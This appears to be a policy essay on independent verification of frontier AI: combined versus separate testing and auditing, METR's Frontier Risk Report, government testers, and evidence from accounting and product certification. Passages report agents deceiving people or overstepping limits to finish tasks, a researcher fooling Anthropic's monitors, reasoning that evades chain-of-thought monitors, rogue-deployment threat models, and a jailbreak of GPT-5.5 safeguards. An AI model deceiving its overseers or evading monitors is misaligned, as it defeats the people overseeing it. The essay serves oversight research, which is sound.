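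The case for a single organisation is weaker at the top of this scale than at the bottom. One small team can carry out a level 1 audit, but level 3 calls for several accredited auditors. At level 4, where the stakes are highest, Brundage and colleagues want more than one organisation involved, with separate teams that share no dependencies verifying the same developer, probably with government involvement.

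### A lead auditor and its specialists

Few organisations, if any, employ experts in biological weapons and network security as well as corporate governance. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a middle course, in which a lead auditor decides the scope, takes responsibility for the conclusions and hires specialists for the work it can't do. For example, a large professional services firm could subcontract to a specialised AI tester, with "flow-down" terms that bind the tester to the same obligations as the lead. The firms could also form a consortium.

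If one organisation does both testing and auditing, a lead auditor who learns in an interview that engineers switch off a monitoring tool during maintenance can ask a security specialist on the same team to find out whether a model could trigger maintenance mode by itself. The specialist reports to the lead, who already knows how often maintenance happens and who approves it, and can judge whether the weakness matters. If the tester and auditor had separate contracts with the developer, the interview notes might never reach anyone able to run the experiment.

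This arrangement makes the lead responsible for anything left unchecked, which solves the problem of two organisations each assuming the other has checked it. It also lets a scarce specialist work on several audits a year. People who would be unsuitable as leads, such as recent employees of a developer, could still take on a narrow technical task under supervision.

But the lead auditor may merely front for a subcontractor. Brundage and colleagues discuss fronting as a way around conflict-of-interest rules, and don't consider it a decisive objection to such rules because it could happen without them. That is a fair defence of the rules, but fronting is a bigger problem for the case for a lead auditor, which depends on the parts being put together by somebody who understands them. If the lead can't tell a generous token budget from an inadequate one, its signature shows readers who is responsible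 for the audit but gives them little further assurance.

An outside inspector could check for fronting by reading the lead's working papers, which should record times when the lead questioned a specialist's result, asked for another run or rejected a conclusion. If the papers from a long audit record none, the lead probably wasn't directing the work. A consortium avoids fronting because each firm can sign its own part, but it may then be unclear who is responsible for the connections between the parts.

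People who want separation also get much of it under the middle course. If the lead only commissions tests, the people who run them and the people who judge them work for different organisations. The remaining dispute is whether the tester should answer to the auditor or to the developer.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR has come closest to doing both kinds of work in one project. Its risk assessments grew out of its model testing, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), and its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 inspired it to attempt the same kind of evaluation across the industry. The result was the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026.

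Between 16 February and 16 March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved the disclosures about itself. The companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

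METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, and divided the question into means, motive and opportunity. To assess means, it ran benchmarks and open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure, and compared the results with what the companies said about their use of agents. When progress was easy to check, the agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at stealth and strategic judgement.

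METR's evidence on motive came from incidents described in public documents, incidents that companies had reported to it privately, and cheating it had caught in its own tests. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or appear to finish, the work. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

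METR thought a small rogue deployment was plausible, but concluded that agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. It expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

METR's assessment of opportunity, which depended on whether monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent, shows most clearly the value of combining the two kinds of work. Many monitors read a model's written reasoning, so they are of little use if the model can do its hard thinking without writing it down. METR measured how well models performed on several benchmarks without written reasoning. Poor scores would be encouraging, but they would not prove that a model could never reason at length in some hidden form. METR also had information about the models' architecture that ruled out long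 chains of step-by-step reasoning outside the written text. In addition, the companies told METR that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. The experiment and the inside information are more convincing together than either would be alone.

METR's attack on Anthropic's monitors is another example. A METR researcher, standing in for a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR still concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. The researcher had planned the attack in private notes, whereas a model would have to plan in reasoning that Anthropic could read. METR judged that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had seen the notes. A reader who saw only the result of the attack might have decided that the monitors were nearly useless.

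According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the breadth of analysis and depth of access made it possible to state the limits of the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. METR wrote this for its supporters and has reason to present the project well, but its work on monitoring supports the claim.

The project fell short of a full audit. METR assessed risk but did not check the companies against a standard. It recorded redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. The project probably falls between assurance levels 1 and 2, because it lasted only a month but covered much more than a single public model. It shows that one organisation can do both kinds of work well, but does not show that the two need to be combined. No separate organisation attempted the same assessment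 using METR's test results, so nobody knows whether one would have reached a worse answer.

### Testing the model as well as reading the paperwork

Fathom, which has spent two years developing the IVO model, argues that verification should go beyond reviewing documents. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, it writes that IVOs must examine models with their own tools and methods, as an independent crash-tester would examine a car, and are "not there merely to confirm that developers are doing what they claim". They must also test the harness and other surrounding software, since testing a model alone would be like crash-testing only the engine.

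A developer can keep weak promises and still release something dangerous, so Fathom wants government to set outcomes that define what is safe enough, and verifiers to check whether a model achieves them. One such outcome might be that no ordinary user can get working help with a nerve agent. An auditor can't check that by reading minutes. Someone has to try to get the help, so the compliance audit itself requires dangerous-capability testing.

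An auditor can check compliance with a procedural standard without testing the model. For example, it can compare dates to see whether a developer finished its tests before release. How far testing and auditing can be separated therefore depends on what the law or the safety framework requires. Developers' own frameworks often contain both procedural rules, such as a deadline for adding safeguards, and rules about test results, such as a threshold score.

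Fathom insists that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter should be separate. It does not ask for a separate auditor, which makes sense if verification is mostly testing. But its argument establishes only that someone independent must examine the model. A specialist could do that and pass the results to an auditor at another organisation. Fathom is one of AVERI's donors, as Brundage discloses, so the two organisations' support for hands-on verification should not count as two wholly independent opinions.

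Testing models and reading documents may not be enough, even together. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks that giving auditors a million documents is as useless as giving them none, and that they mainly need access to people. The engineer who mentioned the unlisted coding model is an example of such a person.

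### Too few experts for two sets of firms

Chiodo also told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise matching each role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. If he is right, separate testing and audit firms would each need many of the same kinds of experts.

Separate testing and audit organisations would have few specialists to share. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised non-profits and government-backed institutes together had a few hundred full-time employees focused on assessing frontier AI. They put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20.

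The capacity wasted by separating testing from auditing depends on how much expert time an auditor needs to judge someone else's tests. Suppose a country has 12 people who can draw out a frontier model's best performance, and each audit needs two of them to run tests. Firms that did both jobs could carry out six audits at once. If a separate auditor needed a third expert full-time for each audit, the country could manage only four. If reviewing the tests took a fifth of one expert's time, it could manage five. METR's review of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments suggests that the second assumption is closer to the truth, at least when the original testers hand over good records.

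The shortage may also ease. Brundage and colleagues propose training academic researchers, who already have many of the technical skills, and letting people without accreditation do narrow technical tasks. Brundage warns that forcing the pace might lead auditors to produce many poor audits to meet unrealistic deadlines and turn a profit. The shortage is a good reason to share specialists, which the lead-auditor model allows. It doesn't justify relying on one or two combined firms, because a flaw in a firm's preferred method would then affect a large share of all audits.

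### Would outside checks solve the self-review problem?

Supporters of a combined organisation could offer several safeguards against the self-review threat.

Requiring auditors to sign their findings is the cheapest safeguard. Brundage and colleagues cite British research that found financial auditing results improved after lead auditors had to sign their own names. A signature should discourage carelessness, and perhaps fronting. It will do less about self-review, because people who have persuaded themselves that a two-line instruction was adequate will sign without hesitation. They will then have their own reputations to protect as well as their employer's.

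Rotation brings in people who did not choose the original method, but if they come from the same organisation, they would still embarrass their employer by condemning its work. A new organisation doesn't have that reason to hold back, but it needs time to learn how a complicated company works, and a level 3 audit depends on a lead auditor who stays for several years. Because the field is small, the newcomers may also have learned their methods from the people they replace.

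Outside review of the tests is more promising, as METR's work on gpt-oss showed. Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body for AI auditors, modelled on the board that inspects the auditors of American public companies. This body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access and compare the conclusions.

They also recommend pre-registration, in which the assessor records its questions, measures and criteria for success before it sees any results. An assessor that has promised at least five attempts at each task cannot easily claim a year later that one attempt was normal practice. Reviewers could also use BenchRisk, which Brundage describes as a benchmark for benchmarks. AVERI suggests that auditors apply it to a developer's confidential tests, and an outside reviewer could apply it to the auditor's own tests. Reviewers still have few detailed rules to enforce. Brundage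 calls AEF-1, which AVERI staff helped to write, an early "bronze standard".

An outside reviewer would need the transcripts, the harness and the budget as well as the final score for the review to work. Somebody other than the assessor should choose the reviewer, and any unresolved objections should reach the people who rely on the audit. Otherwise the assessor could pick a friendly colleague and ignore the criticism. The review would use some of the expert time that a combined organisation is supposed to save, although it could concentrate on the few results that decided whether a model was released.

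Under those conditions, outside review could probably deal with most of the self-review threat. It would not stop auditors from softening a finding because their colleagues need access to the developer's next model. METR offered to let companies withdraw quietly from the Frontier Risk Report because it needed good relations with them, and outside review of every experiment would not have removed that need.

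## The case for leaving the testing to government

Giving the most sensitive tests to a public body would also free testers from needing developers' goodwill, because a public body sells nothing to the companies it examines. Private firms could then audit developers' practices, or the government could do all the testing and auditing itself.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from its first year of work, gives two reasons for testing by the state. People are more likely to believe a tester with no conflict of interest, and a government tester can draw on secret information about who might misuse a model and how. If intelligence officers learned that a hostile group kept failing at the same step in making a toxin, a government tester could check whether a model would get the group past that step. A private tester without security clearance wouldn't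 know which step to check.

### Who checks whom in nine industries

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed argument for a public role. It compares nine regimes for auditing high-risk products and systems, eight in the United States and one in the European Union. For each regime, it identifies who develops the audit method, who collects the evidence and who judges it: a public body, a private auditor appointed by a public body, a private auditor chosen by the company, or the company itself.

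They also rated each industry low, medium or high on up to seven conditions. Four of these make up what they call criticality: how uncertain the risks are, how badly outsiders could be hurt, how much it costs to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. The other three are how much a few companies dominate the market, how rare the auditors' skills are, and how much attention the public pays. The measures are rough: they used salaries to estimate how rare the skills are and Google News results to estimate public attention.

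The table gives each industry's average rating, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The last column shows how many public staff would do this work if the industry had revenue of $25 billion, the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024.

| What auditors examine | Average rating | Public staff, scaled to $25 billion of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | 1,250–2,000 |
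| Safety of civil aircraft | 2.43 | 600–900 |
| Medical software and devices | 2.29 | 100–200 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.0 | – |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.86 | – |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 | 250–400 |
| Credit ratings of securities | 1.5 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Under 30 |
| Radio-frequency devices | 1.43 | Under 30 |

Public bodies tend to do more where criticality is high and a few companies dominate the market. In aviation, they are heavily involved at all three stages. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors. Officials could not examine every radio device, and a faulty radio does less damage than a faulty aircraft.

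Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into three steps for deciding who should do a given audit. First, the government asks whether the audit is critical. If it is, the government should use a public body or an auditor it appoints. Companies should choose their own auditors only where the risks are well understood and the test is standardised. Second, the government asks who has, or could quickly build, the necessary staff, skills and access, and how many audits there will be. Finally, it matches the audit to the kind of auditor whose strengths the audit needs most.

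For AI, the case for government testing depends largely on how much access to the model the tester needs. In a black-box test, the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs, as a customer would. In a white-box test, the tester examines the model's internal workings, and grey-box tests fall in between. Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in grey- and white-box tests for critical risks, such as threats to national security, because these tests are expensive, hard to standardise and likely to reveal ways of causing harm. They want the same for elicitation that uses elaborate software. Much of METR's and Apollo Research's work would therefore become a public job, although a government could appoint either of them to do it.

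Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison shows who does the work in each industry but not how well they do it, and that politics and history also shaped these regimes. Their rating for advanced AI ranges from 1.7, a little below power-grid cybersecurity, to 2.86, above nuclear cybersecurity, depending mainly on how dangerous the technology turns out to be. Someone who thinks the danger is modest could follow the same three steps and leave most of the testing to private firms.

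The public role might also shrink over time. In several industries, including aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies learned from years of access to companies, wrote more standardised guidance and then let private auditors take over some of the work.

### How many testers a government would need

Stein and colleagues estimate that a country the size of the United States would need hundreds of public staff for AI auditing if the risks are high and a few developers still dominate. They got that figure partly by dividing each regulator's relevant staff by its industry's revenue and multiplying by $25 billion. The method is shaky, as they admit. The nuclear figure, for example, is based on just 36 people and a market of about half a billion dollars. If AI revenue quadrupled while the number of developers stayed the same, the estimate would quadruple, even though the government might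 have no more models to test.

Their estimates for individual audits are more useful. They thought each of four demanding kinds of test could, within one to three years and if the risks were high, take 10 to 100 people a month for each model. One of the four is expert red-teaming, in which specialists attack the model or look for dangerous knowledge. At that rate, putting ten models a year through all four tests would take roughly 33 to 333 full-time staff. By comparison, documenting a company's quality management would take one to three people two to eight weeks.

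Even the middle of that range would be a large share of the few hundred specialists Brundage and colleagues counted in the whole field.

### The British and American testers

The UK institute tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and whether they can act without human oversight. It also attacks developers' safeguards. It publishes findings about named models and gives away its testing software, Inspect.

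The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, does similar work. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, which implies that the UK institute gets roughly $80 million. In the spring, Executive Gov (2026) reported that the US centre had new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave the centre versions with reduced safeguards or none. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

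Both testers rely on developers to give them access voluntarily, and neither can stop a release. They now differ most in what they publish. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the US centre to stop publishing on the abilities of leading models. The centre was still publishing nothing in November.

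An executive order of 2 June directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Classified results are of little use to a private auditor. If the NSA found that a model could hack into power stations, an auditor checking whether the developer had responded properly might never learn of the finding.

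### GPT-5.5 and voluntary access

The UK institute's work on GPT-5.5 in April 2026 is a good test of whether a public tester can be independent when access is voluntary. The institute judged it the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks. The model could also complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI still planned to offer a version to the public, with safeguards to block dangerous requests from users the company had not vetted.

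The institute's experts needed six hours to find the universal jailbreak that defeated those safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the fault, and that its own campaigns with outside attackers confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. The institute could not confirm this. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer complained that the public had to rely on OpenAI's own account, and argued that no developer should make the final decision on such a release. Hashim acknowledged that the new safeguards might be sound, and that OpenAI had other protections, such as monitoring requests and banning suspicious accounts.

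The institute showed independent judgement by publishing an unwelcome finding about OpenAI, whose next model it would want to test. OpenAI changed its safeguards in response, but the institute could not require OpenAI to let it test the changes, and OpenAI was free to release the model anyway. Private testers such as METR or Apollo would have been in the same position. A public tester doesn't need a developer's money, but it still depends on the developer for access to the model.

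A law could give the institute a right to test the final version before release. This need not cause a long delay, because experts could retry the old attack within hours. But if they found no new attack in six hours, that would be weak evidence that none exists, because criminals can keep trying for months.

### Politics, pay and speed

Political pressure can affect a public tester, as events in Washington in 2026 show. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the US centre's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that weakened agencies and the administration's openness to outside interests undermine trust in its oversight of AI. Governments are also customers of the companies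 they test. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes technology companies pitching safety measures to keep their federal contracts.

The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It later refused to release key documents about the framework to a non-profit that had sued for them, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Private auditors without access to the framework can't check companies against it.

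Closer ties to the White House may, as some people think, bring the US centre more prominence and perhaps more money, but a better-funded tester that can't publish would be of little help to outsiders. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, proposed a more useful compromise in a letter published in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He accepted that the NSA should handle sensitive cyber work, but asked the administration to let the centre publish its research where possible. One of his reasons was that its reports had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Exposing those flaws helps anyone choosing a model, but it also suggests a bias to watch for, since a government that wants its own companies to win has a reason to publicise rivals' faults first.

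Leadership has been just as unstable. In April the Commerce Department hired a director for the centre and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the head of the centre's parent agency would fill in. He was still doing so in November. A testing organisation that loses its director twice in four months will struggle to keep specialists or plan research that takes a year.

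Congress could make the centre harder to abolish by establishing it in law. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would do this and authorise the centre's funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). To protect the centre's findings, the law would also need to say who can dismiss the director, and to require that findings be published unless there is a specific security reason not to.

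Pay may be harder to fix. In 2024 Stein and colleagues used a salary of up to $182,000 for a deep-learning engineer, the highest in their comparison. At that rate the US centre's entire budget would pay for about 55 engineers, with nothing left for computing power. The UK institute has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a government with enough money and an interesting mission can compete. Stein and colleagues also suggest that governments could keep a pool of accredited outside experts to call on when a new model arrives. That would help with sudden demand too, since public bodies are slow to hire.

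Public testing need not be slow, though developers will worry about delay. In its first year, the UK institute planned three tiers of tests. Automated tests, including checking and reporting, would take one or two weeks. A worrying result would lead to another week or two of manual work, and the most serious cases would get several weeks of attacks by experts and perhaps studies with human volunteers. This would keep most delays short if the quick tests didn't miss the dangerous models, which the institute called an open scientific question.

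### An overseer for private auditors

Stein and colleagues would leave governance audits, most security audits and simple black-box tests to private firms. A public body would accredit the firms, set quality standards and penalise firms that fail to meet them. American accounting already works roughly this way. Private firms audit companies' accounts, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms. The board is semi-public. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, appoints its members and approves its budget, but the board is not a government agency.

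The oversight body that Brundage and colleagues propose would do the same for AI auditors. Suppose a private auditor reports that a developer kept every promise in its safety framework. The overseer inspects the audit's working papers and finds that the auditor accepted a test with a tiny token budget without asking why. It orders the auditor to re-examine the test, and if it finds the same fault in other audits, it withdraws the firm's accreditation. This oversight gives the auditor a reason to be strict that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. Laws that license private verifiers are a step in this direction, and governments already validate private laboratories' tests in parts of computer security.

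An overseer needs fewer people than a public body that does every audit itself, but probably more than Stein and colleagues estimate. For accounting, they count two people at the Commission, one who handles appointments to the board and one who handles its budget, but leave out the board's own inspectors, who do the checking.

The overseer should also be separate from the public tester. Suppose the UK institute tested a model and missed a dangerous ability, and a private auditor later had to judge whether the testing was adequate. If the institute also controlled the auditor's licence, the auditor could not call the testing inadequate without criticising its own regulator. This would recreate the self-review threat within government. The accounting board avoids this problem because it doesn't audit companies itself.

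The most promising form of government testing seems to be one in which public testers handle secret and dangerous material, private auditors check the company's conduct, and a separate overseer inspects the auditors. Politicians could still put pressure on the tester and the overseer, but they would have to influence both to hide a bad result completely. The public tester would also depend on developers for access unless it had a legal right to it.

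### Who should have to prove what

A more radical objection applies to both public and private testers. An adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, argues in *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping* that testing puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree widely about how likely this is and how to prevent it. The adviser argues that developers should therefore have to prove that their research won't kill everyone. Testing programmes instead let the research continue until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous. The UK institute says that its tests can't establish that a model is safe.

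One reader replied to the post by comparing AI with medicines. American companies could once sell drugs with little regulation. In 1962, after a public scandal and decades of weaker laws, Congress gave the drug regulator the power to demand proof that drugs were effective as well as safe. On this view, lawmakers are more likely to demand proof from AI developers if competent testers and workable methods already exist. The reader also pointed out that several jurisdictions, including the European Union and California, have already passed AI laws.

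These points answer the claim that testing is useless without a ban, but only partly answer the claim about proof. A testing regime can place the burden of proof on the developer or on those who think a model is dangerous. If a developer may release a model unless someone proves it dangerous, OpenAI could release GPT-5.5 while it was doubtful whether its repair worked. If the developer must first satisfy an independent tester that the safeguards work, the same doubt would have delayed the release. The second rule answers much of the objection about proof, and it makes testers more necessary.

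A tester can check whether a safeguard stops known attacks, but nobody has a test that can prove a research programme will never lead to catastrophe. A law that required such proof would in effect ban the research, which is what ControlAI wants for superintelligence. Legislators must decide whether the danger justifies a ban, and choosing a better tester won't settle that question.

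## What other industries show about combining checking roles

People who disagree about combining AI testing and auditing mostly reason from incentives, because the field is too young to have produced much evidence. Accountants have argued over a similar question since the 1970s, because the firm that audits a company's accounts often also sells it tax advice, computer systems or consulting, known as non-audit services. Product safety is a different comparison, because laboratories, certifiers and inspectors have divided the work in several ways, some of which have failed badly.

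### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, approved accounts that overstated Enron's earnings by $586 million over nearly five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Andersen's Reputation in Shreds*. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen's other work included advice on the partnerships at the centre of the scandal, for which it charged $5.7 million on top of its audit fee, a committee of Enron's board reported in February 2002. Andersen then had to judge the accounting for those partnerships, so an auditor who objected to it would have been criticising the firm's own advice.

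Andersen's partners knew that Enron was a risky client. At a meeting in February 2001, they discussed the conflicts of interest facing Enron's finance chief, who was earning money from one of the partnerships, and decided to keep Enron as a client. Fox News (2015) reported that they expected fees from Enron to reach as much as $100 million a year and thought they could manage the risks.

Enron went bankrupt that December, and Andersen admitted that it had shredded documents after federal investigators began examining Enron's collapse. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice. The firm gave up its American licences, and its rivals bought most of its business. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but The Washington Times notes that the damage to Andersen's reputation kept it from returning.

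Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 201 bars an auditor from selling these services to a company whose accounts it audits:

- bookkeeping
- design of financial information systems
- valuations and fairness opinions
- actuarial work
- internal audit
- management or personnel functions
- broking, investment advice and investment banking
- legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit

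The accounting oversight board can add to the list of services that auditors may not sell to companies they audit. Tax advice remains legal if the client's audit committee approves it in advance. Auditors can still sell any of these services to other companies, so the law separates the roles for each client without requiring firms to split up.

Enron is weak evidence that consulting compromises audits. Its auditor, Andersen, would have had a financial reason to keep Enron as a client even without the consulting work, because the audit alone brought in $25 million a year. All of Andersen's fees from Enron came to well under 1% of its worldwide revenue, although the partners who ran the account in Houston had much more at stake than the firm did. Researchers had to compare many companies to isolate the effect of consulting.

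### Do consulting fees make auditors lenient?

Before Enron fell, the SEC adopted a rule, *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, that required most public companies to disclose from February 2001 what they paid their auditors for other services. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson collected the first disclosures from 3,074 non-financial companies. According to *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, more than 95% of these companies bought other services from their auditors, while the SEC had believed that only about a quarter of audit clients did. On average, those services made up about half of the auditor's fees.

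Frankel and her colleagues' main test relied on investors punishing companies that miss analysts' profit forecasts. Suppose analysts expect $1.00 a share and the true figure is $0.99. A manager can often add the missing cent by making a slightly more optimistic estimate, such as of how many customers will fail to pay. A strict auditor would challenge the estimate. If consulting fees make auditors lenient, companies that pay high fees should report $1.00 or $1.01 unusually often and $0.99 unusually rarely.

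A typical company's chance of meeting or just beating the earnings forecast was 8% higher in the quarter of companies that spent the largest share of their auditor's fees on services other than the audit than in the quarter that spent the smallest. Companies that bought more of these services also had larger unexplained accruals, the parts of reported profit that depend on judgement and have not yet turned into cash. But the researchers found no link between fees and another common target, a slight improvement on the previous year's earnings. Nelson thought investors cared less about that target at the time.

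DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, used a different measure, the going-concern opinion, which an auditor must issue when it seriously doubts that a client can stay in business. Managers dread these warnings, which can frighten off lenders, so an auditor who wants to please a client has a reason not to issue one. The sample consisted of financially distressed American companies in the 2000 fiscal year, according to Thürheimer's *The Impact of Non-audit Services on Going Concern Opinions Revisited*. DeFond and his colleagues found no significant link between the warnings and consulting fees, audit fees or total fees. They suggested that auditors feared lawsuits and a damaged reputation more than they valued the extra income.

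Both results could be right. Few outsiders would notice a generous estimate worth one cent a share, but many would notice if a company collapsed without a warning from its auditor. An auditor might therefore accept the estimate but still issue the warning. An AI auditor judging its own organisation's test would face a decision closer to the one about the estimate, such as whether a single attempt at each task was enough.

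Even the one-cent result is not secure. *Non-audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* (Lim and Tan, 2008) cites two other teams who used similar measures and found no link. *The Impact of Auditor-Provided Non-Audit Services on Audit Quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023) reviews 124 studies published between 1985 and 2022, including 19 on going-concern warnings. Ten of those 19 found no significant link with non-audit fees, four found fewer warnings where fees were higher, and five got results that varied with the service, the auditor or the period. Across all the measures, the review finds no clear evidence of harm to the actual quality of audits, although most of the British research does find some.

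The evidence on whether auditors appear independent is less favourable to them. Most researchers who studied the behaviour of investors, lenders and other outsiders found signs that they trust an audit less when the auditor earns a lot from other work. For example, share prices often respond less to a company's profit announcements when it pays its auditor high consulting fees. Investors may be wrong to think that the other work harms the audit, but an audit they don't trust is of little use to them.

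The meta-analysis *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality* was less reassuring. It pooled earlier studies and found that higher non-audit fees went with lower-quality accounts, but those studies differed so much that the average is hard to interpret. Researchers can't observe audit quality directly, and each substitute measure has faults. A company may beat a forecast because it had a good quarter rather than because its audit was weak, and formal corrections of accounts are too rare to reveal a small effect. Studies that find a link are also easier to publish than studies that don't, so the published record may exaggerate the harm.

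### Knowing the client better

The studies measure a net effect, so finding no link could mean that consulting fees have no effect, or that their harms and benefits roughly cancel out. Accountants have long argued that consulting work can improve audits. A firm that advises a client on tax might learn that the client plans to close a factory, and its auditors would then know to question the factory's value in the accounts. An auditor who sold only audits might not hear of the plan until the following year.

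The best evidence for this argument is *The Effect of Non-Audit Fees and Industry Specialization*, a study by Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange of 1,791 financially stressed Australian companies between 2004 and 2013. Auditors who earned more from non-audit services gave fewer going-concern warnings, but their decisions were also more accurate. They gave fewer warnings to companies that survived and missed fewer of the companies that failed. If they had been suppressing warnings to please clients, they should have missed more failures. The study can't rule out that companies that buy a lot of advice are easier to judge for some other reason.

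Lim and Tan thought that the effect of selling other services to an audit client might depend on the auditor. In a sample of 1,692 yearly observations of distressed American companies from 2000 and 2001, industry specialists gave more warnings to clients that bought more services from them. Other auditors showed no such pattern. Specialists presumably make better use of what they learn, and they have more reputation to lose in their industry. The effect is fragile, because specialisation made no difference to accruals and Geiger and colleagues found little sign of the effect in Australia.

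Any AI assessor good enough to test frontier models would be a specialist, so these results offer some support to people who want one organisation to do both jobs. However, most consulting is a poor match for dangerous-capability testing. A consultant who advises on a merger doesn't produce the figures that the auditor checks, whereas a tester produces evidence that the auditor has to judge. Actuarial work and internal audit are closer matches. An actuary estimates what an insurer will have to pay in future claims, and an auditor then checks that estimate. Internal auditors test a company's own controls, on which the outside auditor may rely. The review by Quick and colleagues allows a rough comparison:

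| Second job for the audit client | What researchers measured | Quality where the auditor did the second job |
|---|---|---|
| Actuarial work for insurers | Reserves set aside for claims | Worse |
| Internal audit | Risk of fraudulent or misleading accounts | Better |
| Internal audit | Later corrections of accounts | No clear difference |
| Tax advice | Later corrections of accounts | Usually better or no different |

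Each of the first three rows comes from a single study. The actuarial result fits what the self-review threat predicts, but the internal audit results do not. Congress banned both services. A cautious legislator would probably do the same for AI, but the evidence from accounting does not show that such a ban is necessary.

Banning firms from combining roles for the same client would also leave one problem unsolved. One research team in the review compared the local offices of American audit firms and found that offices concentrating on non-audit services had more accounts that later needed correcting. The team attributed this to distraction, with managers putting their attention and best people into the growing business. A firm that tests for one developer and audits another could neglect its audits in the same way.

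European regulators have gone further than American ones in some respects. The European Union bans a list of services and caps fees for the rest at 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years. British regulators told the Big Four to run their audit practices separately from their other businesses by June 2024, under the same owners. When Quick and colleagues wrote their review, researchers had little evidence on whether separating businesses within a firm improves audits. Quick and colleagues judged bans useful mainly for maintaining investors' trust, and thought forcing firms to do only audits would be unnecessarily strict.

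### Laboratories, certifiers and accreditors

International standards divide product safety work among laboratories, certifiers and accreditors. A laboratory under ISO/IEC 17025 must show that it is competent to run particular tests, with calibrated equipment, trained staff and methods that give repeatable results. A certifier under ISO/IEC 17065 uses the test results and other evidence to decide whether a product meets a standard. An accreditor under ISO/IEC 17011 inspects laboratories and certifiers and decides whether to recognise them. The accreditor may not sell the services it accredits, so it does not compete with the bodies it assesses.

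Suppose a manufacturer wants a certificate for an electric kettle. A technician boils it dry, measures how hot the handle gets and records the results. A second person, who took no part in the testing, reads the file, checks that the technician ran every test the standard requires, and decides whether to issue the certificate. If the cut-out switch failed once and then worked on the next nine tries, the second person decides whether that is good enough, rather than the technician who chose to repeat the test.

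These standards don't require testing and certification to be done by separate organisations, though people sometimes cite them as a precedent for that. A certifier may own the testing laboratory. ISO/IEC 17065 requires only that whoever makes the certification decision did not do the evaluation. It is stricter about advice, since a certifier may not design the products it certifies or consult for its clients. After decades of certifying products, engineers have therefore settled on separate people for testing and deciding, and separate organisations for advising and deciding. They can rely on separate people partly because an outside accreditor checks their work.

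### Private laboratories and public decisions in cryptography

Computer security separates the checking roles more strongly. American federal agencies that encrypt sensitive information have to buy products whose cryptography meets a government standard called FIPS 140. A company that wants to sell them an encrypted memory stick first chooses and pays a private laboratory from an approved list. The laboratory reads the design documents and source code and works through a published list of test requirements. It also gives the device sample problems from a government server, which checks the answers. For the higher security levels, the laboratory also tries to tamper with the hardware.

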